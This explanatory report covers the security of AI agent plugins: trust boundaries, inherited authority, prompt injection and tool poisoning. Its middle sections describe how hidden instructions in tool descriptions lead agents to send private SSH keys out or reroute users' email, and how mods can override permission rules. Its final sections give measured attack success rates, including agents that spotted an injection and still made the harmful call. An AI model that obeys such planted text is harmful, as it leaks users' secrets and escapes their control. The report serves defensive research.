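# Plugin security in AI platforms: how plugins gain the host's trust without being checked

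## What a plugin is and how an AI host loads it

Many AI applications accept plugins, which are add-ons that let outside developers supply new instructions, connections or code. One plugin might teach a coding assistant a company's style rules, another might let a chatbot search a booking site, and a third might run a script whenever a file changes. The application that loads the plugin and runs the language model is called the host. Hosts include OpenAI's chat assistant ChatGPT, workflow builders that let people connect a model to their other business software, and Claude Code, a tool for programmers from the AI company Anthropic. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code as able to read a body of code, edit files and execute commands.

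Plugin security depends on what a plugin can do once the host has loaded it and on whether anyone examined it beforehand. A plugin usually acts with the authority of the host and its user, so it matters which files the host reads, which programs it starts, and which text it gives the model during loading.

### The host, the model and the context window

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it relies on the host to do things like open a file or send an email. Before each reply, the host assembles one long input from its own standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents the task needs, and a list of the available tools. This input must fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anything a plugin places there takes up room and adds to the user's bill, or counts against their usage allowance, on every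 turn it stays.

A model acts on the world through tool calls, which are requests written in an agreed format, for instance to run a command or query a database. The host carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle until the task is finished. Anthropic uses "agentic coding" for work in which the AI reads files, runs commands and makes changes on its own while the user watches, redirects it or walks away.

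The model chooses among tools largely by reading their tool descriptions, short texts in which the plugin's author explains what each tool does and when to use it. This creates a security problem because nothing in the context window reliably separates instructions from information. The user's request, a stranger's tool description and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and the model may act on any of them. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the web page as the standard case: a sentence on the page can lead an agent to abandon its task, disclose data or go to another site.

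### The forms a plugin takes

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins in 2023 and has since withdrawn them. Each plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service through the service's API, the set of requests it accepts from other programs. A short structured file called a manifest described the service to the host. The service ran on its developer's machines. Hereiz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least 1,038 plugins in the store, more than half of them in five categories, including data, business and entertainment. The format was specific to ChatGPT, so developers had to build another connector for each additional host.

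Anthropic published a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a host over this protocol. The host requests the server's list of tools, which includes a description of each tool in ordinary language and the format of a valid call. When the model calls a tool, the host forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the context. Some MCP servers run on a remote machine, and others run as a process on the user's own computer. The two look much alike to the model, but they pose very different risks to the files on that computer. ChatGPT's current apps are remote apps built on MCP, so their code stays with the publisher, as it did with the 2023 plugins.

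A skill is simpler. It is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds written instructions for a task, and any scripts or reference material the task needs. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) traces the idea to a shortcoming of Claude Code, which was good at general office work but often didn't know the specific steps that a job in a real company involves. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks developers had put thousands of them on GitHub and written loaders for rival coding agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. On October 22, 2026, it handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that already oversaw MCP. By then more than 70 agent platforms had integrated the format, developers had published a million skills, and users had installed nearly 280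 million copies. According to Jones, in *Agent Skills*, a technical steering committee from several companies will now guide the standard. The roadmap that Anthropic proposed at the handover includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, which is rather late for a format already so widely installed.

A hook is a command that the host runs automatically at a fixed point. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists 33 such points for Claude Code, including the start of a session, the moment a user submits a prompt, and the moments before and after a tool call. The command is often a shell script, but a hook can also send a web request, call an MCP tool or put a question to a model. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* explains that the model interprets a skill's instructions and the outcome can vary, whereas a hook runs whenever its event occurs, without the model deciding anything.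 Anthropic therefore advises developers to put rules that must always hold into hooks, and the same reliability makes hooks useful to an outsider who wants something to happen every time.

Some extensions run inside the host. In Claude Code, a plugin can supply JavaScript functions that the application calls in its own process. Anthropic calls this kind of plugin a mod. Soldani notes that a mod can read and rewrite every prompt and tool call.

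The last form is the bundle, which can combine several of the others. Anthropic defines a Claude Code plugin as a folder of components that the application installs and loads together. These can include skills, hooks, MCP servers, subagents (helper agents with a separate context window) and several other kinds. Anthropic uses "plugin" only for the bundle, but in the broader sense the word covers all of the forms above. Users install bundles from marketplaces, which are catalogues of plugins that may or may not have been reviewed. Hereiz and colleagues collected 8,351 bundles from 2,018 marketplaces on GitHub and found that 34.4% combined more than one type of component.

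The list of components a plugin can contain has kept growing. An early file table from Anthropic listed slash commands (prompts the user calls by name), subagents, hooks and MCP servers, plus a manifest that every plugin needed. The manifest is now optional, and the list also includes skills, connections to language servers (programs that check and navigate code), executables that the agent can call by name, visual themes, mods, and background monitors, which are shell commands that start on their own and pass their output to the model. Soldani reviewed the documentation in November 2026 and found that the list had grown with every release checked for the handbook.

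### Sorting plugins by function

Sorting plugins by what they do stays useful longer than sorting them by file format, because formats change quickly. Some plugins alter the prompt, some wrap an external API, and some run code.

| Form | Where it runs | What reaches the model | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote app | The publisher's servers | Tool descriptions and results | Wraps an external API |
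| MCP server | The publisher's servers or the user's machine | Tool descriptions, server instructions and results | Usually wraps an external API; a local server also runs code on the user's machine |
| Skill | Instructions in the context window; scripts wherever the agent runs commands | A name and description at first, the full text on use | Alters the prompt; runs code if it includes scripts |
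| Hook | Usually the user's machine, outside the conversation | Nothing, unless the hook returns output | Runs code; alters the prompt if it returns text |
| In-process extension (mod) | Inside the host | Whatever it inserts or rewrites | Runs code; can alter the prompt |

A bundle can have all of these functions at once, and the functions in the table naturally overlap. Every API wrapper includes a tool description, so it also alters the prompt. A skill that looks like a page of advice may direct the agent to a script in the same folder. The functions are still worth distinguishing because each needs a different kind of examination. Checking a prompt-altering plugin requires judging how its text is likely to affect a model. The important part of a remote API runs on another company's computer, where the installer cannot read it. Code on the user's own machine can be read, but it raises the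 same concerns as any program from a stranger.

### From marketplace entry to first session

Hereiz and colleagues examine a bundle called python-api-plugin, which contains most of the common components. It has two skills, one with conventions for writing APIs and one for summarising proposed changes to the code. It also has a subagent for security reviews, a hook that runs a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes and untidy style), and an MCP server for GitHub. Anthropic documents one installation procedure for every such bundle, and no step in it reviews what the components do. Soldani points out that the word "install" covers several decisions in that procedure: to trust a catalogue, to fetch particular files, to switch the plugin on, and to authorise what its components do.

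The procedure starts with a marketplace, a repository or folder whose marketplace.json file lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace automatically the first time a user opens an interactive terminal session. To add any other marketplace, the user types a command with its address. Claude Code then reads the file and shows the plugins in a browsing panel. At this point, no component of python-api-plugin has run and none of its text has reached the model.

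The user then names the plugin in an install command. Anthropic explains that, within a session, this command opens a details pane before it installs anything. The pane shows the plugin's description and can list the skills, hooks, MCP servers and other components to be installed. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, it may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Soldani observes that even a full list shows only that there is a hook, not what the hook runs. A user who installs from the ordinary command line, outside a session, can name a new marketplace in the same command, and Claude Code adds it without asking for confirmation.

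The user then chooses whether to enable the plugin for all projects on the machine, for everyone who works on one repository, or for one person in one repository, and Claude Code records the choice in a matching settings file. Colleagues on a shared repository still have to download the plugin themselves. Claude Code then copies the files into its plugin folder in the user's home directory, and installs and enables any other plugins that the plugin declares as dependencies. Some plugins are installed by running a command named in the marketplace entry. Claude Code shows the user this command and asks them to accept it. If they do, outside code can run before the plugin has loaded. Installing a plugin also enables it unless its author chose otherwise.

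After installing a plugin, Claude Code reads its manifest, plugin.json, if there is one. Anthropic specifies that without a manifest, Claude Code loads any components it finds in the standard locations: SKILL.md files under the skills folder, hook definitions in hooks.json, and MCP servers in .mcp.json. If the plugin's author has declared settings, such as an access token for an outside service, Claude Code prompts the user for them and stores the sensitive values in the operating system's credential store. By default, the marketplace entry can add skills, commands and subagents to those in the manifest, and its hooks for a given event replace the manifest's hooks for that event. Someone who reads only the plugin's own repository may therefore miss some of what loads.

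The plugin often becomes active at once; otherwise it loads when the user reloads plugins or starts the next session. Its MCP server then starts and runs alongside the session, as a process on the user's machine if the server is local. The linter hook runs only when its event occurs. If the plugin had a session-start hook, it would run at this point, before the user typed anything. Anthropic warns that whatever the plugin runs, "it runs as you", with the user's own privileges on the computer.

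Little text enters the context window at this stage. The model receives the name and description of each skill and subagent, and receives them again on every turn. From the MCP server it gets the tool names and any general instructions, but a tool's full specification is left out until the model needs it. The hook adds no text. Anthropic designed loading this way to save space, but it also affects security, because the short descriptions largely determine which longer texts the model reads later.

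In the walk-through by Hereiz and colleagues, the user first asks the model to add an endpoint (an address at which a web service answers requests), write tests, run a security review and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the new code into a project). The request matches the description of the API-conventions skill, so the full text of its SKILL.md enters the context, and the model follows it when writing the endpoint. The edit triggers the hook, which runs the linter, and the linter's output reaches the model only if the check fails. The model hands the security review to the subagent, which works in its own context window with its own instructions and returns only a final result. Then the second skill loads, and the model calls the GitHub MCP server, which opens the pull request. The link enters the context, and the model reports it to the user.

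All of this can happen without the user mentioning the plugin by name. After the work is done, and until someone disables the plugin, its descriptions stay in the context of every session in its scope, its MCP server starts with each session, and its hook runs at every matching edit, including edits for tasks that have nothing to do with APIs.

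## The trust boundary and the authority a plugin inherits

Once installed, python-api-plugin runs code under the user's own account without exploiting a flaw. It can do this because it is inside the host's trust boundary and has the ambient authority of a program running on the user's machine.

### Trust boundaries and ambient authority

A trust boundary is a point where a system checks data or code before trusting it. The border between two companies or two computers is a trust boundary only if such a check happens there. Claude Code, for example, has a trust boundary around project folders. A repository's settings files can contain hooks, and in an interactive session Claude Code doesn't run them until the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. Anthropic warns that a session started by a script never shows the dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so the same hooks can run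 in a folder that nobody has approved.

People also use "trust boundary" for the area inside the line. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* uses the term this way when it supports "one trust boundary per gateway". OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines and can message through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the gateway is its central process. People who operate the same gateway should already trust one another, because OpenClaw does not try to protect them from each other.

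Ambient authority is power that a program has because of where it runs, rather than because it was granted that power for a task. On a desktop computer, a program can usually open any file that the user who started it can open. The operating system checks the user's account but not the program's purpose, so a linter that needs one source file could also read the user's tax return. The alternative is to give a program only what its task requires, as when a phone gives an app only the one photo the user picked.

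### Inherited authority and privilege escalation

Privilege escalation happens when a program gains a power that the system's rules withhold from it, usually through a flaw. A plugin rarely needs to do this, because the agent may already have access to the user's files, mailbox and GitHub account. Installing the plugin doesn't extend that access, but it gives an outsider influence over how the agent uses it, since the plugin's text joins the instructions that the model may follow and the host starts the plugin's code. Plugin code that runs on the user's machine has the permissions of the user's account and no more.

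OpenClaw counts plugins as part of its trusted computing base, meaning the components that must behave well for the whole system to be secure. Installing a plugin gives it the same trust as any local code on the gateway's machine, and OpenClaw expects plugins to read files and run commands there. A valid security report must show that something got past a boundary, for instance a plugin that loaded without authentication or code that escaped a sandbox. Malicious behaviour by a plugin that the operator installed is not enough. GitLab's March advisory, *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), covers the function that plugins use to run commands and only clarifies where the boundary lies.

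This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since no patch can remove a power that the design grants on purpose. It is much less useful as a guide to safety. If a plugin copies a user's files, the same files are exposed whether or not it broke a rule, and the plugin may never appear in a list of known vulnerabilities.

### A remote app that exchanges text with the host

The authority a plugin inherits depends on where it runs. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how data reached the developers of ChatGPT's 2023 plugins. The model read the plugin's API specification, chose which request to make, and filled in the fields the developer had defined. ChatGPT carried nearly all the traffic between user and plugin, with exceptions such as logging in to the plugin's own service.

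| | Within a remote app's reach | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Whatever the model puts in a request, which can include the user's own words, plus details such as the user's country | Files on the user's machine; any part of the conversation that the model does not pass on |
| Change | The model's context, through descriptions and results; data on the app's own service; outside accounts that the user has linked | The user's files and the host's settings |
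| Send | Replies to the host; anything it has received, from its own servers to anyone | Traffic from the user's machine |

A remote app is the most contained of these designs because it has no ambient authority on the user's computer. The developer still influences how much of the user's data the app receives, because they can define a field that requests the user's entire query when a few keywords would be enough.

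In a chat, users can also give a plugin more access than the platform's design does. A plugin called AutoInfra1 managed servers over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer. In a test conversation, it prompted the user to add its public key to the server's list of accepted keys and then share the server's address. Anyone who complied would have given the developer a way to log in to that machine. Another plugin, ChatSSHPlug, directly requested passwords or private keys.

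### A local MCP server that runs as the user

A local MCP server starts with the session, so its code can run before the model calls any of its tools.

| | Within a local MCP server's reach | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any file the user's account can open; its own environment variables, which often hold access keys; the contents of calls the model makes to it | The live conversation, except for what the model passes on or the host saves to disk |
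| Change | Any file the account can write, including the user's own settings for the host; other programs, by starting or stopping them; the model's context, through descriptions and results | Files that belong to other accounts or to the system |
| Send | Anything it has read, to any address the machine can reach | Destinations that a firewall or sandbox blocks |

Nearly everything in the middle column is ambient authority. A weather server needs a network connection and a place name, yet it starts with access to the user's documents and saved credentials. Even if its author never uses that access, anyone who later takes over the code can.

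### An extension inside the host's process

An in-process extension has the same access to the machine and also runs inside the program that is supposed to supervise the model. Claude Code's mods work this way and are on by default. Soldani writes that, besides rewriting prompts and tool calls, a mod can submit a prompt as if the user had typed it, message another of the user's sessions, approve a tool call before the user is asked, and call a model at the user's expense.

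Other hosts also give plugins broad access. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, an OpenClaw plugin can inspect or change agent runs, tool calls, message flow and the installation of other components. Mods for Letta Code, Letta's coding agent, can add tools that can use anything the agent's process can reach.

| | Within an in-process extension's reach | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Everything a local MCP server can read; every prompt and tool call; keys stored in the host's settings | Little that the host itself can read |
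| Change | Everything a local MCP server can change; prompts and tool calls before they take effect; in some setups, the host's decision to allow a call | In Claude Code, the appearance of the permission prompt |
| Send | Anything it has read, to any address the machine can reach; prompts in the user's name; requests to a model on the user's account | Destinations that a firewall blocks |

The table combines powers from Claude Code and OpenClaw, and not every host offers all of them. Claude Code has one advantage over an ordinary local server. Soldani explains that a mod can reach files, processes and the network only through a dedicated interface, so a user can find out what it is able to do by listing its calls, without running it. But the mod still runs with the user's authority.

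### What a host's permission rules cover

Many hosts let users write rules about what the agent may do. The host checks each of the model's tool calls against these rules before carrying it out, but the rules do not necessarily bind plugins, even though users would naturally expect them to. According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for a matching "deny" rule, then an "ask" rule, then an "allow" rule, and enforces the result regardless of the model's instructions.

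Code that a plugin starts, such as a local MCP server, sends its file requests directly to the operating system. The operating system checks that the user's account has permission to open the file, then returns the contents. The host never receives the request, so it can't apply its own rules.

A developer can forbid Claude Code to read a project's .env file, which commonly holds passwords and keys. Claude Code then blocks the model from opening the file with the reading tool or a familiar shell command. Anthropic states that the rule does not apply to a separate process that opens the file itself, such as a Python script. A plugin's server or hook can be such a process. A user can also forbid the model to call any of a server's tools, but that rule does not restrict what the server's process does on its own.

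The sandbox in Claude Code leaves a similar gap. It restricts the shell commands that the agent runs and any processes those commands start. Soldani concludes that the rules and the sandbox cover the model's tool calls but not the code that a plugin runs by itself.

OpenClaw's host has a different structure, but its *Tool and agent permissions* also tells operators to treat plugins as trusted code, because they run in the gateway's process. One of OpenClaw's sandboxing options puts the agent's tools in a container but leaves the gateway and its plugins on the host machine, so it confines the model's commands but not the plugins. Operators can confine both by running the whole gateway in a container.

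Even for tool calls, a host may rely on the plugin's description of itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a call to an app or MCP tool if the tool's author has labeled it destructive. This protects users when the model carelessly uses an honestly labeled tool. A dishonest author could leave the label off, and this safeguard would then not apply.

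Mods can also affect the rules themselves. If an organisation manages the machine's settings, or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account, a call that a deny rule refuses stays refused by default even when a mod approves it. Otherwise, Anthropic says, the mod's approval overrides the rule. A mod can also skip a prompt that the user would have seen without it. In plan mode, where the agent is meant to propose changes before making them, a mod can approve only reading.

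On an unmanaged machine, a user's deny rule is not a boundary for mods, though few people who write such a rule are likely to realise this. When a plugin gets round the rule, it looks a lot like privilege escalation, but the mod is using a documented feature for its intended purpose.

### Attacks between users, platforms and plugins

When ChatGPT plugins were only a few months old, Iqbal and colleagues proposed the framework that best organises these risks. They started with known attacks on websites, phones and connected household devices, and kept those that could apply to a language model with plugins. They then derived new attacks from what users, plugins and the platform can each do. They sorted the attacks by the attacker's goal and the pair of parties involved, without assuming that any party can trust another.

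To keep the list realistic, the researchers examined 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, along with a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and API specification, then installed and tried the plugins that looked risky. They found 35 plugins that could harvest user data and 27 that could help hijack a user's account on another service. The researchers stress that the behaviour may result from bugs or poor practice, and they did not establish that any developer meant harm.

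PDF Exporter, a plugin that turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, illustrates an attack surface between a plugin and a user. In the researchers' test, the text sent to its server included the user's login credentials. The plugin needed the conversation to make the PDF, but its privacy policy said that it collected no personal information, and the researchers found nothing in its specification that would filter such information out.

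AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, was the observed case of a plugin affecting the platform. Its description included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered an Urdu request in English without calling the plugin. The effect lasted for the rest of the session. The instruction was fairly harmless, but it shows that an enabled plugin can control a conversation even when nobody is using it.

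A request meant for one plugin could go to another, as happened with two shopping plugins, Tira and Jio. Tira belonged to the shop tirabeauty.com, while Jio came from another company and covered several shops, including that one. When a user had enabled both and asked specifically to shop at Tira, ChatGPT chose Jio based on the plugins' overlapping descriptions and sent the user's data to the other company.

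The framework also treats the platform as a possible attacker. In one test, the researchers enabled Tira, which sold beauty products, and another shopping plugin, then asked for shoes. ChatGPT returned Tira links that didn't work. The researchers thought ChatGPT had probably invented the results, which could make users lose trust in a plugin that had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI thanked the researchers for their report but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. The disagreement resembles the one over OpenClaw's reporting policy. Most of these plugins did not need to break through a boundary, because the platform had already placed them inside it, so their behavior would not count as a vulnerability if the term requires a breach.

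The framework's treatment of descriptions, results and competition between plugins still applies well to MCP servers and skills, which also add text to the model's context. It applies less well to local code because it describes a system in which the platform stood between the plugin and everyone else. A local server can reach the user's files without going through the platform, and an extension running inside the host's process can act against the user, the host and other plugins from there.

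### The objection that users have consented

One might reply that installing a plugin is voluntary, and that anyone who installs one has chosen to trust its author. OpenClaw's security model rests on this idea. Anthropic likewise makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them, and encourages them to write their own MCP servers or use those of providers they trust. The reply has some merit, because a coding tool that could not access the user's code would be useless, and people have installed ordinary software on similar terms for decades.

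Consent determines who accepts the risk, but does not mean anyone has examined the plugin. Kapner (2026) observes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that most developers run the install command without reading any of the source code. The details pane is little help, since it names a plugin's components without showing what they do.

Trusting one plugin author can also mean trusting strangers. Pluto Security, a security firm, describes a plugin with a skill that bundles an MCP server. The server calls an outside web service, and the model then follows the service's reply. The user approved a single installation and may know nothing about the other parties.

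The person who consents to a plugin may not be the one it harms, because a developer's machine often holds an employer's keys or customers' data. Some employers therefore have reason not to let individual staff make the decision. Defra, the UK's environment department, warns in *Claude Code plugin marketplace* that plugins expand the agent's trust boundary. It has not yet approved plugins for delivery work, and it asks teams to consult its AI specialists before installing any for that purpose.

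## Plugins that change what the model reads

A plugin can change what an agent does without running any code on the user's machine, by adding to or rewriting the model's input. A filter rewrites the user's message before the model receives it, while a hook can add a paragraph alongside the message without changing it. Skills and tool descriptions also add text, which the host usually passes on without checking the instructions in it.

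### How a host assembles the context

The details differ a good deal between hosts. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined 12 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and found that each had its own rules about which files to read, when to read them and how to label them. A typical session goes roughly like this:

| When | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
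|---|---|---|
| Launch | The system prompt | The host's maker |
| Launch | Memory files, which hold standing notes about the user or project | The user, colleagues or the agent itself |
| Launch | Names and descriptions of skills and tools | Plugin authors |
| The user sends a message | The message, after any filter has rewritten it, plus whatever hooks add | The user and plugin authors |
| The model chooses a skill | The full text of SKILL.md | The plugin author |
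| A tool returns | The result | The plugin author, or anyone whose content the tool fetched |

Some plugins can change even the first row. Soldani notes that a Claude Code plugin can replace the main session's system prompt as soon as the user enables the plugin.

Hosts do label these pieces of text. The companies that train models define roles for messages and train the models to favour the instruction with the higher role when two conflict. OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google have four. The labels help when, for example, a web page contradicts the user, because the page arrives as a tool result and ranks below the user's message.

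Labels that rank text are much less help against a plugin, because they depend on where the host puts the text, and the host may put a stranger's text somewhere important. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which the host puts each skill's short description in the system prompt. A sentence from an unknown author can therefore have the same rank as the host's own rules. The ranking is also only a tendency the model learned in training, and no part of the host stops the model from following a low-ranked instruction.

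Text can also move up the ranking. For example, an agent might save part of a web page to a memory file, which the host loads in later sessions under a more trusted role. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation. They found 282 sources of context that were vulnerable to this or to a related attack, in which text outlasts the session it came from. They built working attacks against all 12 agents. Versions of Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, released since then are meant to reduce the problem.

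Prompt injection is even harder to detect in skills. Many defences rely on being able to separate instructions from data, so that a command in the middle of an email looks out of place. Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a defence has to distinguish harmful instructions from legitimate ones.

### A translation filter, step by step

Suppose a developer who prefers to write in Spanish installs a filter that translates each message into English before the model receives it. A mod could do this in Claude Code. The developer types "Borra los registros antiguos, pero no los de marzo". The host passes the sentence to the filter, which returns "Delete the old logs, but not the ones from March". The host then places the English sentence in the context as the user's message, and the model deletes the right files.

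The filter worked as advertised, but the developer had to trust it with the whole message. It will also receive every later message, including any password the developer pastes in by mistake. This access can't be narrowed, because the filter has to read whatever it translates. If it sends the text to an online translation service, the messages also leave the machine.

The model never received the Spanish text. If a bug had dropped the second half of the sentence, the model would have received a clear request to delete all the old logs. The host's permission rules are little help because they do not compare the agent's command with what the developer typed.

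Now suppose the filter's author adds to every translation a sentence asking for short answers, to save users money. This is harmless, and some users might like it. The developer would notice only that the replies had become shorter, and would probably assume the model was the cause. The extra sentence also arrives under the user's role, so a model trained to rank users above tools would give it more weight than text from a tool.

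The host does not compare the message the user wrote with the one the model received. It could show the user both versions side by side, but this would be of limited help with a translation plugin, because a person who installs one may not be able to judge the translation.

A hook that only adds text is easier to supervise, since the user's original message stays in the context. A plugin might use one to supply today's date or the project's naming rules with every prompt. The model may still follow the added text where it conflicts with the user's message.

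### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description or in other text the server supplies about the tool, such as notes on its input fields. It works because the host gives the model the full description, while the user often sees only a name and a summary.

The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), which also promotes the security firm's own products for protecting agents. The firm tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It wrote an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers, and used the tool's description to instruct the model to read a settings file and a private SSH key and send their contents in a spare input field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed those instructions. Nobody had examined the description before it reached the model, so the only remaining check was Cursor's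 request that the user confirm the call. The confirmation box did not show the full input, so the key was hidden from the user.

In a second experiment, the firm connected Cursor to two servers. One was trustworthy and could send email. The other offered the addition tool again, but with a description claiming that all email had to go to a different address. The agent sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It showed that the attacks in both experiments can work, but gave no success rates.

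The second experiment did not depend on the agent using the addition tool, because the tool's description was already in the context when the model decided how to send the email. Hosts ask for approval when the model calls a tool, so a tool it never calls triggers no request. AMZPRO's instruction to always reply in English had worked the same way in 2023.

Shadowing is also an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority on their behalf. The malicious server could not send email itself, so it relied on the agent, which the user had allowed to send email for good reason. A permission rule that allows the agent to send email would not block the attack, because the agent is the one sending the message. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, attributes the weakness to models that "will trust anything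 that can send them convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads).

Forbidding descriptions from mentioning other tools would block many honest ones, since honest authors often do this, for instance to tell the model that a neighbouring tool is better for text files. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, built a simple scanner that checked descriptions for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but it also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, six of them because they referred to a sibling tool. Some of the attacks it missed were worded as company policy or written in another language, and some were not in a description at all.

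### Measurements across models and hosts

The first large test of tool poisoning, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), came a few months after the demonstration. The researchers built 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, each case pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned description. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction, so the poisoned tool itself never ran.

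The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. The most effective type, which kept the user's request but changed a detail such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden text, which is a rather fragile kind of safety.

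The benchmark fed descriptions to models through a single standard setup, so it could not show whether some hosts protect their users better than others. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared hosts directly. In November 2025 they tried four attacks on seven hosts: reading private files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script. Of the 28 combinations, they judged 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. They judged Cursor unsafe against all four attacks. Five of the seven hosts did not check descriptions before passing them to the model, and the other two, Gemini CLI and the editor extension Cline, checked them only in part.

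Huang and colleagues recommend Cline and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat application, for sensitive work. But their results don't reliably rank the hosts, because the hosts did not all run the same model. Cursor used its default mix of models, Gemini CLI used one of Google's, and several others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers credit some of the safe results to refusals by Claude rather than to anything the host did, so a host with weak protections could look safe because its model refused.

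Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, separated the two much better. In July 2026 they ran the same 18 models and 45 attack scenarios through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and, for comparison, a direct connection to the model, making 9,720 combinations. They also planted a fake secret and set up a server to record anything that reached it, so they could tell a model's attempt to leak the secret from an actual leak.

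Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a result. In about 65% of those successes, the evidence was a harmful tool call that the agent issued. In another 23%, the agent contacted the attacker's server, and in 12% the server received the planted secret. The 12% figure is lower than it would be in a real attack, because many scenarios directed the agent to a stand-in tool that recorded the call and sent nothing.

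Nine of the 12 setups had nearly the same success rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 deliberately checked tool descriptions. The two lowest rates were unintended effects of design. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call, even though the model had requested it. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code.

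### Whether stronger models solve the problem

The choice of model made a far bigger difference than the choice of framework. These are some of the rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured:

| Model | Maker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 14.5% |
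| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 43.7% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 49.7% |

The results for Anthropic's models support the view that the problem is being solved as models improve. The three newest models tested all had rates below 2%, roughly a tenth of the previous generation's rate. Claude Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason, whereas such refusals were almost absent a year earlier. The result for Fable 5 excludes cases in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model answered, so part of that model's protection may come from the filter.

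Newer or more capable models did not always do better. Mistral Large 3 is newer than Mistral Large 2 and did about twice as badly. Wang and colleagues had earlier argued that capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. When they switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, its rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. Size predicted vulnerability less consistently, since the larger Qwen3-14B did better than the 8B model with reasoning on or off. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each company puts into this kind of safety training matters more than a model's size or age. That seems the most plausible reading of their table, although they did not test it directly.

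DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the 2026 study, which is a reason for caution about all these numbers. The two teams used different attack texts and definitions of success, and possibly different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so a low rate could mean that a model recognises the attack or only that it makes fewer tool calls.

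A smaller comparison found modest progress. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents, and compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five attacks relied on the wording of a description. The success rates of three fell by 13 to 18 percentage points, one stayed at 36% on average, and one failed against every model. Two other attacks, which exploited the protocol more than the wording, still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average. The averages are harder to compare because the newer group includes a Google model with no older counterpart.

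The main weakness in the case for stronger models is that the 2026 framework study used published attack techniques and gave every model the same texts. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may have met similar attacks in training. A real attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works. *SkillJect* (2026) tested this with skills. Crude malicious instructions never succeeded against any model, but automatically refined ones succeeded about 29% of the time against both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 90% of the time against three others. Success meant that the agent ran a hidden script, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for tool descriptions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also older than Claude Fable 5. Still, a model that resists every familiar attack can evidently remain vulnerable to new ones.

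Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from carrying it out. Only 10 attacks in the framework study succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

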